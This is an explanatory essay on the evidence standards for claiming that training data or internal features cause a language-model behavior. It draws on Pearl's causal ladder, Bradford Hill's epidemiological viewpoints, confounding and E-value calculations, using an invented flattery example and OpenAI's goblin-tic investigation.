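# Evidence standards for claiming that training data or internal features cause a model behavior

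## What does it mean to say that data or a feature caused a behavior?

A causal claim about a language model says that something in its training or its internals makes it behave as it does. For example, a developer may trace a model's tendency to refuse harmless requests to one batch of training examples, or a researcher may report that a pattern of internal activity makes a model lie. Teams act on such claims when they drop a dataset, change a reward or build a monitor. The evidence ranges from a correlation across a handful of models to repeated experiments, and people use the word "caused" for all of it. Epidemiologists also have to judge causes from imperfect evidence, because they can rarely experiment on the people they study. The methods they have developed include the viewpoints that the statistician Austin Bradford Hill published in 1965.

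Suppose a chat model flatters its users in 40% of its replies. Its developer trains the same model again without one dataset, a collection of customer-service conversations, and the new model flatters users in 25% of its replies. The claim that the dataset caused the flattery can mean several things, and the two percentages support only some of them.

### From training data to activations

A language model continues text by assigning a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The software uses these probabilities to draw one token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. The model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple processing units called neurons, with connections of varying strength between them. Training sets these strengths, which are numbers called weights.

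The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides model development into stages. Developers first collect and filter data. In pretraining, the model processes billions or trillions of examples while an algorithm adjusts its weights to reduce its mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips and produces a "base model" with broad knowledge. Post-training follows. In supervised fine-tuning, developers continue training the model on a dataset chosen for a particular purpose. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, and the training procedure rewards the desirable ones and penalizes the rest. The reward may reflect human preferences between answers or, for mathematics and code, whether the answer is correct. A training run is one complete training of a model from a given starting point. Each run has its own random seed, a number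 that fixes chance elements such as the initial weights.

Every stage of training contains a possible cause of the flattery. The pretraining text may contain a lot of polite correspondence, the customer-service conversations may be full of compliments, and the people who judged answers during reinforcement learning may have preferred agreeable ones.

A model's weights are fixed after training, but its activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes as it processes text, change with each prompt. A feature is a direction or unit in those activations that researchers take to represent a concept. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), a paper on causal claims in interpretability research, notes that "feature" may mean a single neuron, a direction that combines many neurons, or an element of a dictionary that a second network has learned from the activations. The paper defines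 features purely geometrically and treats whether any given feature means something as an open empirical question. Researchers who call something a "flattery feature" therefore need separate evidence that it represents flattery.

### What the claim compares

At the center of a causal claim is a contrast, the two situations that it compares. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, define the effect of a change to a training recipe as the average outcome with the change minus the average outcome without it, with the rest of the recipe the same. In the invented case:

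effect = E[flattery rate, training with the dataset] − E[flattery rate, training without it] = 40% − 25% = 15 percentage points

where E stands for an average over training runs.

"Without it" could mean that the developer trained on less data or replaced the customer-service conversations with others. If blunt book reviews replaced them, the reviews could have caused some of the fall to 25%. The possible cause can also be larger than a dataset. *Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (2025) treats a whole training stage in the same way, as something that either occurred or did not.

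The claim must also specify a behavior, meaning a measurable tendency of the model's outputs on a stated set of inputs. Flattery might mean any praise of the user, or only praise that the user's work does not deserve, and a 15-point difference on one measure could be no difference on the other. The inputs matter just as much, because a model may flatter people who share their poems but never people who ask about train times. A developer could then change the overall rate of flattery by changing the mix of prompts.

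A causal claim also concerns a population of models, because training involves chance. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) treats each training run as a single draw from the distribution of models that the same dataset could have produced. If the developer in the example made one run of each kind, part of the 15-point difference may be due to chance. Comparing averages across runs can also miss an effect. In a small regression task, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that removing one training example shifted the average prediction most, while removing another moved the average only modestly but sharply increased the spread between runs. A dataset might likewise leave the average level of flattery unchanged but make it vary much more from run to run. An effect also may not carry over to other training recipes. König and colleagues point to work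 in which conclusions about the best training data flip when other training settings change.

The contrast, behavior, inputs and population together define the estimand, the exact quantity a study is trying to measure, as distinct from the method used to estimate it. Two studies of "the effect of the dataset on flattery" can disagree without either being wrong if they measured different quantities. The same is true for the effect of a single training example. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that a different choice of behavior measure can reorder the most influential examples, even when every calculation is exact.

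### Data, features, and data by way of a feature

Data affects a model during training by changing its weights, while a feature acts later, each time the model writes a reply. The claim that the dataset caused the flattery compares two trained models. The claim that a feature causes the flattery compares two ways of running one trained model, using the same weights and prompts, with the feature intact and with it removed. Neither claim implies the other. A flattery feature might have formed in pretraining, before the model was trained on any customer-service conversations. The conversations might also increase flattery through thousands of small changes that no single feature captures.

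People often make a stronger claim than either of these, that the dataset caused the flattery through the feature. The feature is then a mediator, an intermediate variable through which a cause produces its effect. Good evidence for the two simpler claims is not enough to establish this one. Suppose that removing the feature lowers flattery by 10 points in both models, from 40% to 30% in the first and from 25% to 15% in the second. The dataset and the feature both raise flattery, but the gap between the models is still 15 points, which suggests that the dataset acts through something else. If removing the feature instead lowers the first model to 25% and leaves the second at 25%, the gap closes, as one would expect if the dataset worked through the feature. A researcher who tested the feature only in the first model could not confidently tell these two cases apart, because flattery falls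 in that model in both.

### General claims and single cases

A causal claim can be about rates, such as "this dataset raises flattery," or about a single event, such as "this document produced this reply." *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) frames the single-event question as how a model's prediction would change if a particular training example were different or absent, and notes that answering it directly, by retraining without the example, usually takes too much computation.

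The general claim can be true even when the single-case claim is false. In the invented case, some of the flattering replies would have been flattering anyway, since a model that never saw the dataset still flatters a quarter of the time. Conversely, one strange document may cause one strange reply without visibly changing how often any behavior occurs.

### Three rungs of causal questions

The computer scientist Judea Pearl has formalized these distinctions. His *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) sorts questions into association, intervention and counterfactuals, which Joshi and colleagues call the rungs of a ladder.

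Association concerns what an observer would expect to see. It is written P(y|x), the probability of y among cases where x happens to hold. For the invented model, the question is whether models whose training included the dataset flatter more than models whose training did not. A survey of existing models can answer it.

Intervention concerns what happens when somebody changes something, which Pearl writes as P(y|do(x)). Here, the question is how often the model will flatter if the developer removes the dataset and retrains the model. The difference from a survey is easy to miss when studying data. *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks* (2026) distinguishes selecting datasets that happen to have a property from intervening to give datasets that property. In its setup, small automata generate artificial text, and a language model's score depends partly on which automaton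 produced its training data. Selecting datasets by a property therefore also changes which automata are in the sample, and the scores may shift for that reason alone.

Counterfactuals concern what would have happened in a past case if something had been different. For example, a model was trained on a dataset and later praised a user's weak business plan. The counterfactual question is whether it would still have praised the plan if the developer had left the dataset out.

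Joshi and colleagues state that evidence from one rung does not justify a claim on the next. In their example, if activations at some layer predict whether a model will refuse a request, a researcher may say that refusal is decodable from that layer. If replacing those activations changes how often the model refuses, the researcher may say that intervening there changes refusal under the tested conditions, but not that this is *the* refusal mechanism. In a pilot study, they compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 papers with the methods behind them and found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. They assigned claims to rungs partly by verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which many researchers use loosely, so the figure is a better measure of ambiguous wording than of error.

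*Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) restates a theorem of Bareinboim and colleagues that supports this rule. The theorem shows that the causal models whose lower-rung facts settle the higher-rung ones form a set of measure zero. For almost any system, then, a rival explanation fits every observation but gives different answers about interventions. Added assumptions, called identification assumptions, can make it possible to answer questions about interventions from observations. For example, if a researcher knows and has measured every factor that influences both the suspected cause and the behavior, comparing models that are alike in those factors will show what an intervention would do. Pearl points out that in the simplest case of this kind, the data cannot test the assumption.

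Measuring the effect of an intervention can leave a counterfactual question unanswered. Suppose both invented models get the same 100 prompts, and the one trained with the dataset flatters on 40 while the other flatters on 25. If those 25 prompts are all among the 40, the dataset made the difference for 15 of the 40 flattering replies, or 37.5%. If they are all among the other 60, the dataset made the difference for all 40 and also prevented flattery on 25 prompts. Pearl cites the test that civil courts use, which is whether the injury would more likely than not have been absent but for the defendant's action. For a flattering reply picked at random from the first model, the two rates allow that probability to be anywhere from 37.5% to 100%, so they don't establish whether the dataset meets the test. If the second model had flattered on fewer than 20 prompts, the lower limit would have been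 above 50%, and the dataset would have met it.

Medical researchers can often go no further because, as Pearl observes, nobody can re-run a trial on patients who took a drug to see how they would have fared without it. A model developer, however, can give both models the same prompts and count the overlap. When the software always picks the most likely token, the same prompt gives at least approximately the same reply each time, so re-running the model with one change answers the counterfactual question about that change.

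Random sampling of replies complicates claims about a single case. Beckers (2025) argues in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* that re-running the model is still enough when the prompt is what changes. The rival approach is to prefer counterfactual replies that stay close to the original. Claims about training data involve a further source of chance, because a model retrained with the same recipe might flatter users on different prompts. Anyone making a single-case claim has to state what they are holding fixed, which for training data includes many things.

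### Confounders, and necessary, sufficient and contributing causes

A confounder is a third factor that influences both the suspected cause and the behavior, which can create a misleading association between them. If developers who use customer-service data also tend to reward agreeable answers, their models will flatter more even if the data has no effect. König and colleagues give calendar time as a real example. Newer model families need less computation to reach a given benchmark score, but the gain may not come from better architecture, because developers also tuned their training data toward the benchmark tasks over the same years. Confounding can also arise inside a model. Activations at one layer may predict refusal only because an earlier layer encodes some other concept that affects both.

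A cause is necessary if the behavior would not occur without it. For example, exposure to Welsh is necessary for a model to reply in Welsh. A cause is sufficient if it produces the behavior regardless of other conditions, such as a change to one layer's activations that makes a model praise every user on every prompt. Joshi and colleagues warn against inferring necessity from sufficiency. Even if changing a component can produce a behavior, other pathways may produce it too.

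The dataset in the invented case is neither necessary for flattery, since 25% of replies are flattering without it, nor sufficient, since 60% are not flattering with it. It is a contributing cause, meaning that it acts alongside other causes to make the behavior more frequent or stronger. Most claims about training data should probably claim no more than this. *Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) rewrites documents in a model's pretraining data and then repeats that part of the training. It explicitly adopts this standard, requiring a measurable change in behavior after a controlled change to the data, but not that the altered property be the only cause or that the behavior disappear.

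Contributions measured this way may not add up to the total. If leaving out the dataset cuts flattery by 15 points and leaving out human feedback cuts it by 30, the two reductions sum to 45, more than the original 40, because some of the flattery depends on both. When several causes are each sufficient alone, which is called overdetermination, removing any one of them changes nothing, so their contributions sum to less than the total.

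## How does epidemiology judge causes, and what carries over to models?

Epidemiologists mostly compare groups of people as they find them, much as a researcher might survey finished models. Their best-known finding is that smoking causes lung cancer, and the long argument over it shaped how they judge evidence.

### The case against smoking

In England and Wales, recorded deaths from lung cancer rose from 612 in 1922 to 9,287 in 1947. Some doctors thought better diagnosis explained the rise. Others suspected tobacco, or the fumes from cars, tarred roads and gasworks. Doll and Hill (1950), in *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung*, tested the tobacco theory with a case-control study, in which researchers start with people who have a disease and look back for differences between them and people who do not. Interviewers questioned 709 lung cancer patients from 20 London hospitals. For each one,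 they questioned a patient of the same sex and age group who did not have cancer, usually in the same hospital. Of the 649 men with lung cancer, 2 were non-smokers, compared with 27 of the 649 men without cancer.

The odds of being a smoker were therefore 647 to 2 in one group and 622 to 27 in the other, which gives an odds ratio of about 14. For a rare disease, the odds ratio is close to the risk ratio, which is the rate of disease among exposed people divided by the rate among unexposed people. The estimate is imprecise because there were so few non-smokers, with a rough 95% confidence interval of 3 to 59.

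Doll and Hill also looked for other differences between the groups. More of the cancer patients lived outside London, probably because people traveled there for treatment at specialist centers. The difference disappeared when Doll and Hill compared only patients from district hospitals without such centers.

Thun (2005), in *When truth is unwelcome*, counts five case-control studies of smoking within nine months of 1950. All relied on what people remembered after they had fallen ill. A prospective study avoids this problem by recording habits before illness appears. In October 1951, Doll and Hill sent a questionnaire to the doctors on the British Medical Register, and investigators followed the men for decades. In his 1965 lecture *The Environment and Disease*, Hill gave the yearly death rates from lung cancer as 0.07 per 1,000 among non-smoking doctors, 0.57 among those who smoked 1 to 14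 cigarettes a day, 1.39 for 15 to 24 and 2.27 for 25 or more. The smokers' rates were 8, 20 and 32 times the non-smokers' rate.

By 1964, advisers to the US Surgeon General had found the association between smoking and lung cancer in 29 retrospective and 7 prospective studies. Nobody had run a randomized trial. In *Toward AI epidemiology*, Tempest-Walters (2025) treats this history as a precedent for managing AI risks without understanding the systems' internals, since governments acted on smoking decades before anyone knew the molecular mechanism.

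### Nine viewpoints

In his lecture, Hill asked when an observed association justifies concluding that one thing causes another. He cared whether changing the suspected cause would make the disease more or less frequent, which is a question about intervention in Pearl's sense, and he declined to define "cause" philosophically. He then set out nine viewpoints from which to study an association.

| Viewpoint | Question about a disease | Counterpart for a model |
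|---|---|---|
| Strength | How many times higher is the rate among exposed people? | How far apart are the rates of the behavior with and without the suspected cause? |
| Consistency | Do different people find the association in different places and by different methods? | Does it recur across seeds, model families, prompts and measures? |
| Specificity | Does the exposure go with this disease and not with others? | Does the suspected cause change this behavior and leave unrelated ones alone? |
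| Temporality | Did the exposure come first? | Did the data enter training, or the feature become active, before the behavior appeared? |
| Gradient | Does more exposure go with more disease? | Does more of the data, or a stronger feature, go with more of the behavior? |
| Plausibility | Does known biology offer a mechanism? | Does knowledge of training offer one? |
| Coherence | Does the claim fit the other known facts about the disease? | Does it fit the other facts about the data and the model? |
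| Experiment | Does the disease decline when people remove the exposure? | Does the behavior change when researchers retrain without the data or edit the feature? |
| Analogy | Does a similar exposure have a similar effect? | Has similar data, or a similar feature, had this effect in another model? |

Hill said that none of his nine viewpoints could provide indisputable evidence for or against a cause, and that none "can be required as a sine qua non." He said they could help people decide whether some other explanation fits the facts as well as cause and effect, or better. Tests of statistical significance cannot answer that question, he added, because they deal only with chance.

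### Strength and consistency

A large effect is hard to blame on a confounder. Suppose that smoking were harmless, and that some inherited trait both inclined people to smoke and gave them lung cancer. If the trait raises the death rate from r to r + d, and a share p₁ of smokers and a smaller share p₀ of non-smokers have it, then

ratio of death rates = (r + d·p₁) / (r + d·p₀) ≤ p₁ / p₀

If a trait other than smoking explained why smokers die of lung cancer at nine times the rate of non-smokers, it would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. Hill argued that investigators would easily detect anything so closely tied to smoking. Smokers die of coronary thrombosis at no more than twice the rate of non-smokers, so he found it much easier to imagine that diet or lack of exercise explained that difference.

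This argument is weaker for a survey of models, because very strong confounders are common. A company may use the same customer-service conversations, the same reward and the same instructions to human raters in every model it makes. Even a huge difference between two companies' models then cannot show which of these caused it. In a retraining experiment that changes only the dataset, strength matters much less. A small difference is good evidence if it clearly exceeds the variation between training runs.

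The strength of an effect also varies with circumstances. Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, describe causes as components that produce a disease only in combination, so a component looks strong where the other components are common. If the customer-service conversations increase flattery only in models that later receive a reward for agreeable answers, their measured effect will depend on how many of the surveyed models received that reward. Strength also depends on whether the effect is measured as a ratio or a difference. Rises in flattery from 25% to 40% and from 1% to 16% are both 15 points, but the first is a ratio of 1.6 and the second a ratio of 16. Hill preferred ratios for judging causes and differences for counting extra deaths.

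Agreement between studies makes it less likely that a result is due to chance or to a mistake in just one of them, but it does not help with a mistake they all share. Hill gave the example of a study that asks ulcer patients about recent crises at home and compares them with hernia patients. A man whose wife has just left him must still go to the hospital with a perforated ulcer, but he can postpone a hernia operation. Ulcer patients will therefore report more crises even if crises never cause ulcers, and repeating the study exactly will give the same wrong answer. Fisher (1958), in *Cigarettes, Cancer, and Statistics*, complained that later research on smoking had largely repeated the same kind of observation. The prospective studies partly addressed this complaint because they did not rely on sick people's memories, but an inherited trait could have confounded them too.

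Researchers can repeat a small training run with new seeds as often as they like, which helps rule out chance but doesn't fix a poor measure of flattery. Agreement between models from different companies is weaker evidence than agreement between independent models, because developers draw on overlapping web text, fine-tune the same openly released base models, and train new models on the outputs of older ones. If ten models inherited a behavior from a common ancestor, they count as a single observation.

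*Assessing causality in epidemiology* (Shimonovich, Pearce and colleagues, 2020) separates differences between results that have a known reason from those that do not. If a dataset increases flattery in large models but not in small ones, and the small models never learned to recognize when a user wants praise, the claim that the dataset increases flattery in large models still holds, though an unexplained difference would weaken it.

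### Specificity, and a way to make it formal

Hill's best example of specificity was a group of about 1,000 workers and pensioners from a nickel refinery in South Wales. From 1929 to 1938, 16 of them died of lung cancer and 11 of cancer of the nasal sinuses. National death rates predicted about one death from lung cancer and less than one from nasal sinus cancer. Deaths from other cancers and from all other causes were close to the expected numbers. Poverty or general ill health would probably have raised those numbers too, so the pattern suggested that the refinery was the cause.

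Hill warned against insisting on specificity, because one cause can have many effects. Milk once spread scarlet fever, diphtheria and typhoid, so investigators who expected each cause to produce only one disease would have wrongly ruled out milk as a cause.

A narrower version of specificity has lasted better. *The Bradford Hill considerations on causality* (Höfler, 2005) gives the epidemiologist Noel Weiss's example of bicycle helmets. If helmets work, cyclists who wear them should have fewer head injuries than other cyclists but about as many injuries elsewhere. If they have fewer of both, helmet wearers are probably more careful riders, and their care explains part of the difference. Injuries elsewhere are a negative control outcome, which the confounder (careful riding) can affect but the suspected cause (helmets) cannot. Shimonovich and colleagues recommend negative controls in place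 of specificity, although they admit that good ones are hard to find in medicine.

Researchers can easily measure hundreds of other behaviors in a model, but it is hard to know which ones the suspected cause cannot affect. Suppose models trained on the customer-service conversations also agree more often with users' mistakes about physics. The developers' reward for agreeable answers might be responsible. But all of a model's behaviors depend on the same weights, so the conversations might have taught a general habit of pleasing people that extends to physics.

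Miao (2025), in *Leveraging specificity for causal inference in observational studies*, turns specificity into a statistical test for studies that cover several suspected causes and several outcomes, all influenced by an unmeasured confounder. In the simplest version,

Γ = β + δα

Here Γ stands for the observed associations between each cause and each outcome, β for the true effects, and δα for the confounding. For any one pair, the confounding is the product of δ, which reflects how closely the confounder is associated with the cause, and α, which is how strongly the confounder affects the outcome. We can observe only Γ, the sum of the true effect and the confounding.

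The product form produces a recognizable pattern. In a survey of many models, the hidden confounder might be developers' preference for agreeable answers, and it might be twice as strongly associated with dataset B as with dataset A. If neither dataset has any effect, B's association with every behavior will be twice A's. If B's association is instead twice A's for apologies, emoji and exclamation marks but five times A's for flattery, the confounder cannot be the whole explanation. Comparison with further datasets can then show whether A or B is the exception.

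If every dataset affected every behavior, no exception would stand out. Miao therefore assumes upper limits on how many causes an outcome has and how many outcomes a cause affects. These limits concern true effects, whereas Hill's specificity concerned observed associations, so a confounder that creates associations everywhere does not violate them. The limits can be loose when a researcher is only testing whether an effect exists. With ten possible causes, the researcher might assume only that at most eight affect the outcome. Estimating effect sizes requires stricter limits, including that each cause affects at most half of the outcomes.

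Smoking seems a poor fit for such assumptions because it causes many diseases. Miao answers that tobacco smoke contains over 7,000 chemicals, some with much narrower effects. Evidence strongly implicates certain nitrosamines in lung cancer, while 4-aminobiphenyl may contribute to bladder cancer. Researchers could likewise divide the customer-service conversations into compliments, apologies and refund offers. That may not be enough, since each part might still shift most behaviors a little. Miao includes a sensitivity analysis for such small effects, but the paper's real example is about obesity in mice, not language models.

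### Time order and dose

A diet may lead to a disease, or the early stages of the disease may change what people eat. Höfler argues that time order is the only requirement among Hill's nine viewpoints, and that Hill missed this when he called none of them indispensable. A later review, *Causal Inference in Non-Allergic Asthma Associated with Obesity*, credits Hill with calling time order indispensable, but his lecture contains no such statement.

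A training log can show the order in which a model encountered its data. If a checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved partway through training) flatters users before the customer-service conversations appear, those conversations did not start the flattery, though they may have increased it. The order is less clear across model versions, because a developer may have chosen the conversations in response to the previous model's rudeness. A model also processes its own earlier words as it writes, so a "flattery feature" that becomes active only after the first compliment may be an effect of the flattery rather than a cause.

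Among British doctors, the death rate rose with every step in cigarettes smoked, and Hill thought this gradient added a great deal to the simple comparison of smokers with non-smokers. Shimonovich and colleagues give gradients less weight because a confounder can easily produce one. In their illustration, tuberculosis becomes more common as people drink more, but only because overcrowding increases along with drinking. A real cause may also show no gradient if it acts only above some threshold.

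With models, the experimenter can set the dose by training on none, half or all of the conversations, or by adding a feature's direction to the activations at increasing strength. Developers' habits cannot explain a dose-response gradient produced this way, but side effects of the dose still can. Adding more conversations means training longer or using less of some other data, and adding the direction at high strength may make all of the model's output worse.

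### Plausibility, coherence and analogy

Hill thought a plausible mechanism was helpful but did not require one, because what seems plausible depends on the knowledge of the day. He quoted a 19th-century essayist who thought it absurd for a ship's passenger with typhus to blame the vermin on board, although lice do spread typhus.

For models, plausibility is even weaker evidence. Theories of training are not good enough to rule out strange effects, and it is easy to invent a mechanism for almost any result. For example, someone could argue that training on customer-service conversations should increase flattery because staff compliment people, or that it should reduce flattery because staff are brisk and businesslike.

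Coherence means that a causal claim should not seriously conflict with other knowledge. The claim that smoking causes lung cancer fit the facts that the disease had become more common as cigarettes did and that men, who smoked more, got it more often. Shimonovich and colleagues find little independent use for coherence, partly because it is hard to distinguish from plausibility. It may be more useful for models, because researchers can inspect so much. They can search the conversations for the compliments the model uses most, or check whether older models that were not trained on those conversations use the same compliments.

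Because thalidomide and rubella were known to cause birth defects, Hill was ready to accept weaker evidence that another drug or virus did the same. Two language models may be more alike than two drugs, but König and colleagues note that conclusions about data can reverse when other training settings change. An analogy between models is therefore better treated as a reason to test a causal claim than as a substitute for testing it.

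### Experiment

Hill expected the strongest support to come from experiments, or from events that resemble them. One such event occurred when many British doctors cut down on cigarettes. *Mortality in relation to smoking*, a 20-year follow-up, found that lung cancer became relatively less common among them while other cancers did not. Burney (1959), then the US Surgeon General, noted that former smokers had a lower risk than people who kept smoking, especially if they had stopped at least ten years earlier.

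However, people who give up smoking may differ from people who do not. Randomization solves this by letting chance decide who receives the suspected cause, so the groups are, on average, alike in everything else.

Here developers can get much stronger evidence about models than epidemiologists usually have, because they can train two models from the same initial weights and change only the dataset. Removing the dataset from the next commercial release gives weaker evidence, because a new release usually brings other changes too. If the new model flattered users less, that result would be closer to the experience of the doctors than to a trial.

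### Why the list fails as a score sheet

Many researchers count how many of Hill's viewpoints an association satisfies. *Dietary Glycemic Index and Load and the Risk of Type 2 Diabetes* gives one point for each and rates confidence in causation as low for 1 to 3 points, moderate for 4 to 6 and high for 7 to 9. In *The physical activity paradox and all-cause mortality*, two assessors rate each viewpoint as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied.

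Savitz, Pearce and Rothman (2025) object in *Hill's Considerations Are Not Causal Criteria* that no algorithm of this kind can establish a cause. They regard a causal conclusion as a tentative explanation that becomes more credible as it holds up against rival explanations, including bias and chance.

The invented flattery case shows how a total score can mislead. Suppose that the customer-service conversations have no effect, but that developers who like agreeable answers both use more of these conversations and reward agreeableness more heavily. A survey of models could then find a strong association that recurs across companies and grows with the amount of data. The conversations come before the flattery, a causal link is plausible and conflicts with nothing known, and other polite data has had a similar effect. The association scores 7 out of 9, or "high" confidence, although all seven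 points are compatible with confounding by the developers' preference.

*Vitamin D and Health*, a 2026 paper, argues that the case for a cause grows with the number of criteria satisfied, and that satisfying them is in several respects stronger evidence than a positive randomized trial. Its main reason is that a trial typically tests a single dose in a selected group, while the criteria draw on a much larger body of evidence. Trials can be too narrow to answer the question that matters. But a larger body of evidence does not remove an error shared by all of it, and counting the criteria satisfied does not show whether such an error exists.

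Critics of using Hill's viewpoints as a score sheet have mostly kept the viewpoints but reinterpreted them using modern causal reasoning. *An evolved interpretation of Austin Bradford Hill's causal viewpoints* (Lesko and Fox, 2025) relates them to potential outcomes (the outcomes the same person would have with and without an exposure) and to causal diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects. To draw a diagram, researchers must state which confounders they think exist, so others can dispute specific arrows.

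Shimonovich and colleagues also compare the viewpoints with GRADE, a widely used system for rating medical evidence. GRADE starts randomized trials at high certainty and observational studies at low certainty. It raises the rating of observational evidence for a large effect or a dose-response gradient, and lowers the rating of any evidence for problems such as bias or unexplained inconsistency. This is still a kind of scoring, but most adjustments are tied to a specific way the evidence could mislead. Raising the rating for a gradient is harder to defend, because a confounder can easily produce one.

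Savitz and colleagues recommend quantitative bias analysis, which calculates how much of an association a suspected error could explain. Suppose a survey finds 15 points more flattery in models trained on the conversations, and that a reward for agreeable answers adds 30 points wherever developers use it. If 80% of the models with the conversations had this reward and 30% of the others did, the expected bias is

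30 × (0.80 − 0.30) = 15 points

and the reward explains the whole difference. If the shares were 60% and 40%, it would explain only 6 points. A researcher who does not know the shares can try a range of values and report which of them would eliminate the effect. Höfler favors this approach too, but warns that it cannot correct for biases that nobody has thought of. He also argues that most of Hill's viewpoints lose their value as a causal system becomes more complex and less well understood, which is not encouraging for language models.

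The amount of evidence needed depends on the decision. Lesko and Fox stress Hill's advice to weigh evidence in light of the policy it would inform. A developer might reasonably drop a cheap, replaceable dataset on evidence too weak to justify retraining its largest model.

### How models differ from patients

Researchers can repeat a model's training, or edit its internals and then restore them exactly. They can also have much better records than epidemiologists. Doll and Hill had to rely on patients' memories and found that the detailed smoking histories were not strictly accurate. One man who was recorded as a non-smoker in his hospital notes admitted that he had smoked very heavily until a few years before. A training log can list every document in the order the model processed it. Outside researchers can seldom see these logs for commercial models, so mainly developers have this advantage.

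Doll and Hill could interview hundreds of patients, but a developer can seldom afford to train a large model twice. Most retraining experiments therefore use small models, much as medical researchers use laboratory animals. Hill pointed out that arsenic can cause skin cancer in people, although nobody had demonstrated this in any other animal. Similarly, an effect missing from a small model may still exist in a large one.

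Measurement is also difficult. According to Tempest-Walters, early cholesterol tests were so inaccurate that researchers could not reliably link cholesterol to heart disease until more than 500 laboratories had adopted a common reference method. Researchers who measure model behavior in thousands of replies often use another language model as the judge. Tempest-Walters calls this the main difference between "AI epidemiology" and epidemiology. Unlike a blood test and a patient, the judge and the model it grades are the same kind of system, and biases they share may make the graded model look better than it is.

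Tempest-Walters proposes scoring the advice that AI systems give to professionals and studying whether the scores predict harm. Judge models tend to agree with confident assertions and to give higher scores to longer outputs and to outputs from their own model family. The proposed safeguards include a judge from a different family, written scoring rules, reference documents and a comparison with human experts. These reduce the problem, but Tempest-Walters accepts that some dependence will remain.

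In a small demonstration, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro graded treatment plans that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a board of specialists wrote for 19 fictional rheumatology patients. It graded all 57 plans twice and gave the same score for agreement with medical guidelines 84% of the time, but this consistency did not make the scores valid. On how well the evidence supported each plan, GPT-4 averaged 2.11 on a three-point scale and the specialists 1.95. Tempest-Walters attributes the specialists' lower score partly to their use of sound evidence from outside the one guideline that Gemini had received.

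A causal claim can still hold when the judge is inaccurate, provided its error rates are the same for both models. Suppose a judge catches 80% of flattering replies and wrongly flags 10% of the others. True rates of 40% and 25% will then be measured as 38% and 27.5%, so the effect shrinks from 15 points to 10.5 but is still visible. Unequal error rates are more dangerous because they can hide the effect. If the judge was also trained on the customer-service conversations, it may misclassify their style of compliment as ordinary politeness and catch only half of the flattery in the model trained on them. The measured rates become 26% and 27.5%, and the dataset appears harmless. Researchers can detect this problem by having people grade a sample of replies from each model, then calculating the judge's error rates separately for the two.

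## How much can be learned by observation alone?

Investigations of strange behavior usually start with released models, which are expensive to retrain but give the developer plenty of outputs to study. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes one such investigation. From GPT-5.1 onward, the company's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI concluded that a reward in training had caused this, but did not report a retraining experiment.

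### From a word count to a suspect

In November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words in the check. They found that use of "goblin" had risen by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, while use of "gremlin" had risen by 52%.

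A before-and-after difference like this has several possible explanations. The new model may have used the word more often in response to the same kinds of requests, or users may have been asking about different things, such as a popular fantasy game. The word may also have been picked because its use rose. Some words will become much more common in any given month, and people notice those and ask colleagues to check them.

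Two releases may also differ by chance, because each is usually a single training run. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained a small model 60 times using rewards the model gave itself. The runs started from the same weights and used the same prompts in the same order, but one produced a "Party loyalist" and another produced a model that professed love for the universe. Self-assigned rewards probably magnify chance more than ordinary training does, so this toy project shows only that chance can produce such differences.

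Counting words is also a rough way to measure a tic. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) defines a tic as a recurrent expression "only weakly tied to local communicative need", and recommends comparing a model's text with other text that has a similar purpose and audience. A simple count would include "goblin" in an answer about a fantasy game, which is not a tic. When OpenAI looked for other creature words, it classed "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tics, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

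Mentions increased again with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found a pattern. They were concentrated among users who had selected ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. This option added a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message) that asked for playful language, among other things. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. Dividing each group's share of mentions by its share of responses gives

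rate ratio = (66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) = 26.7 / 0.342 ≈ 78

so "goblin" appeared about 78 times as often under Nerdy as elsewhere.

### How strong would a confounder have to be?

People who choose a nerdy personality may also talk more about fantasy games. The E-value, a statistic introduced by Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding, measures how strong such a confounder would have to be to fully explain an observed ratio.

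*A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) derives it from a model like the one for smoking and an inherited trait, again assuming that the suspected cause, here the Nerdy prompt, has no effect. Let a be how many times more common the confounder is under Nerdy than elsewhere, and b how many times more likely a goblin is when the confounder is present. The observed ratio, RR, is largest when every Nerdy response has the confounder. A share 1/a of the other responses then has it, so

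RR ≤ b / (1 + (b − 1)/a) = ab / (a + b − 1)

If a and b are equal, the smallest value that satisfies this inequality is the E-value:

E-value = RR + √(RR(RR − 1)) = 78 + √(78 × 77) ≈ 155

If a and b differ, the larger must exceed 155 and the smaller must exceed 78. For comparison, the textbook gives an E-value of about 21 for smoking and lung cancer, based on a risk ratio of 10.7 in 1958 data.

Fantasy games could easily meet one of these conditions, since goblins may well be 155 times as likely to appear in conversations about them as in other conversations. The other condition is much harder to meet. If just 2% of responses outside Nerdy concerned fantasy games, such responses could be at most 50 times as common under Nerdy, even if Nerdy users discussed nothing else. In that case, fantasy games could not explain the whole ratio.

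The formula is meant for risks, here the probability that a response contains "goblin" at least once. OpenAI counted mentions, and one response can contain several. If Nerdy responses that mentioned goblins averaged three mentions and other responses that mentioned them averaged one, the risk ratio would be 26 and the E-value about 51. That is still large, but the 155 is only a rough figure.

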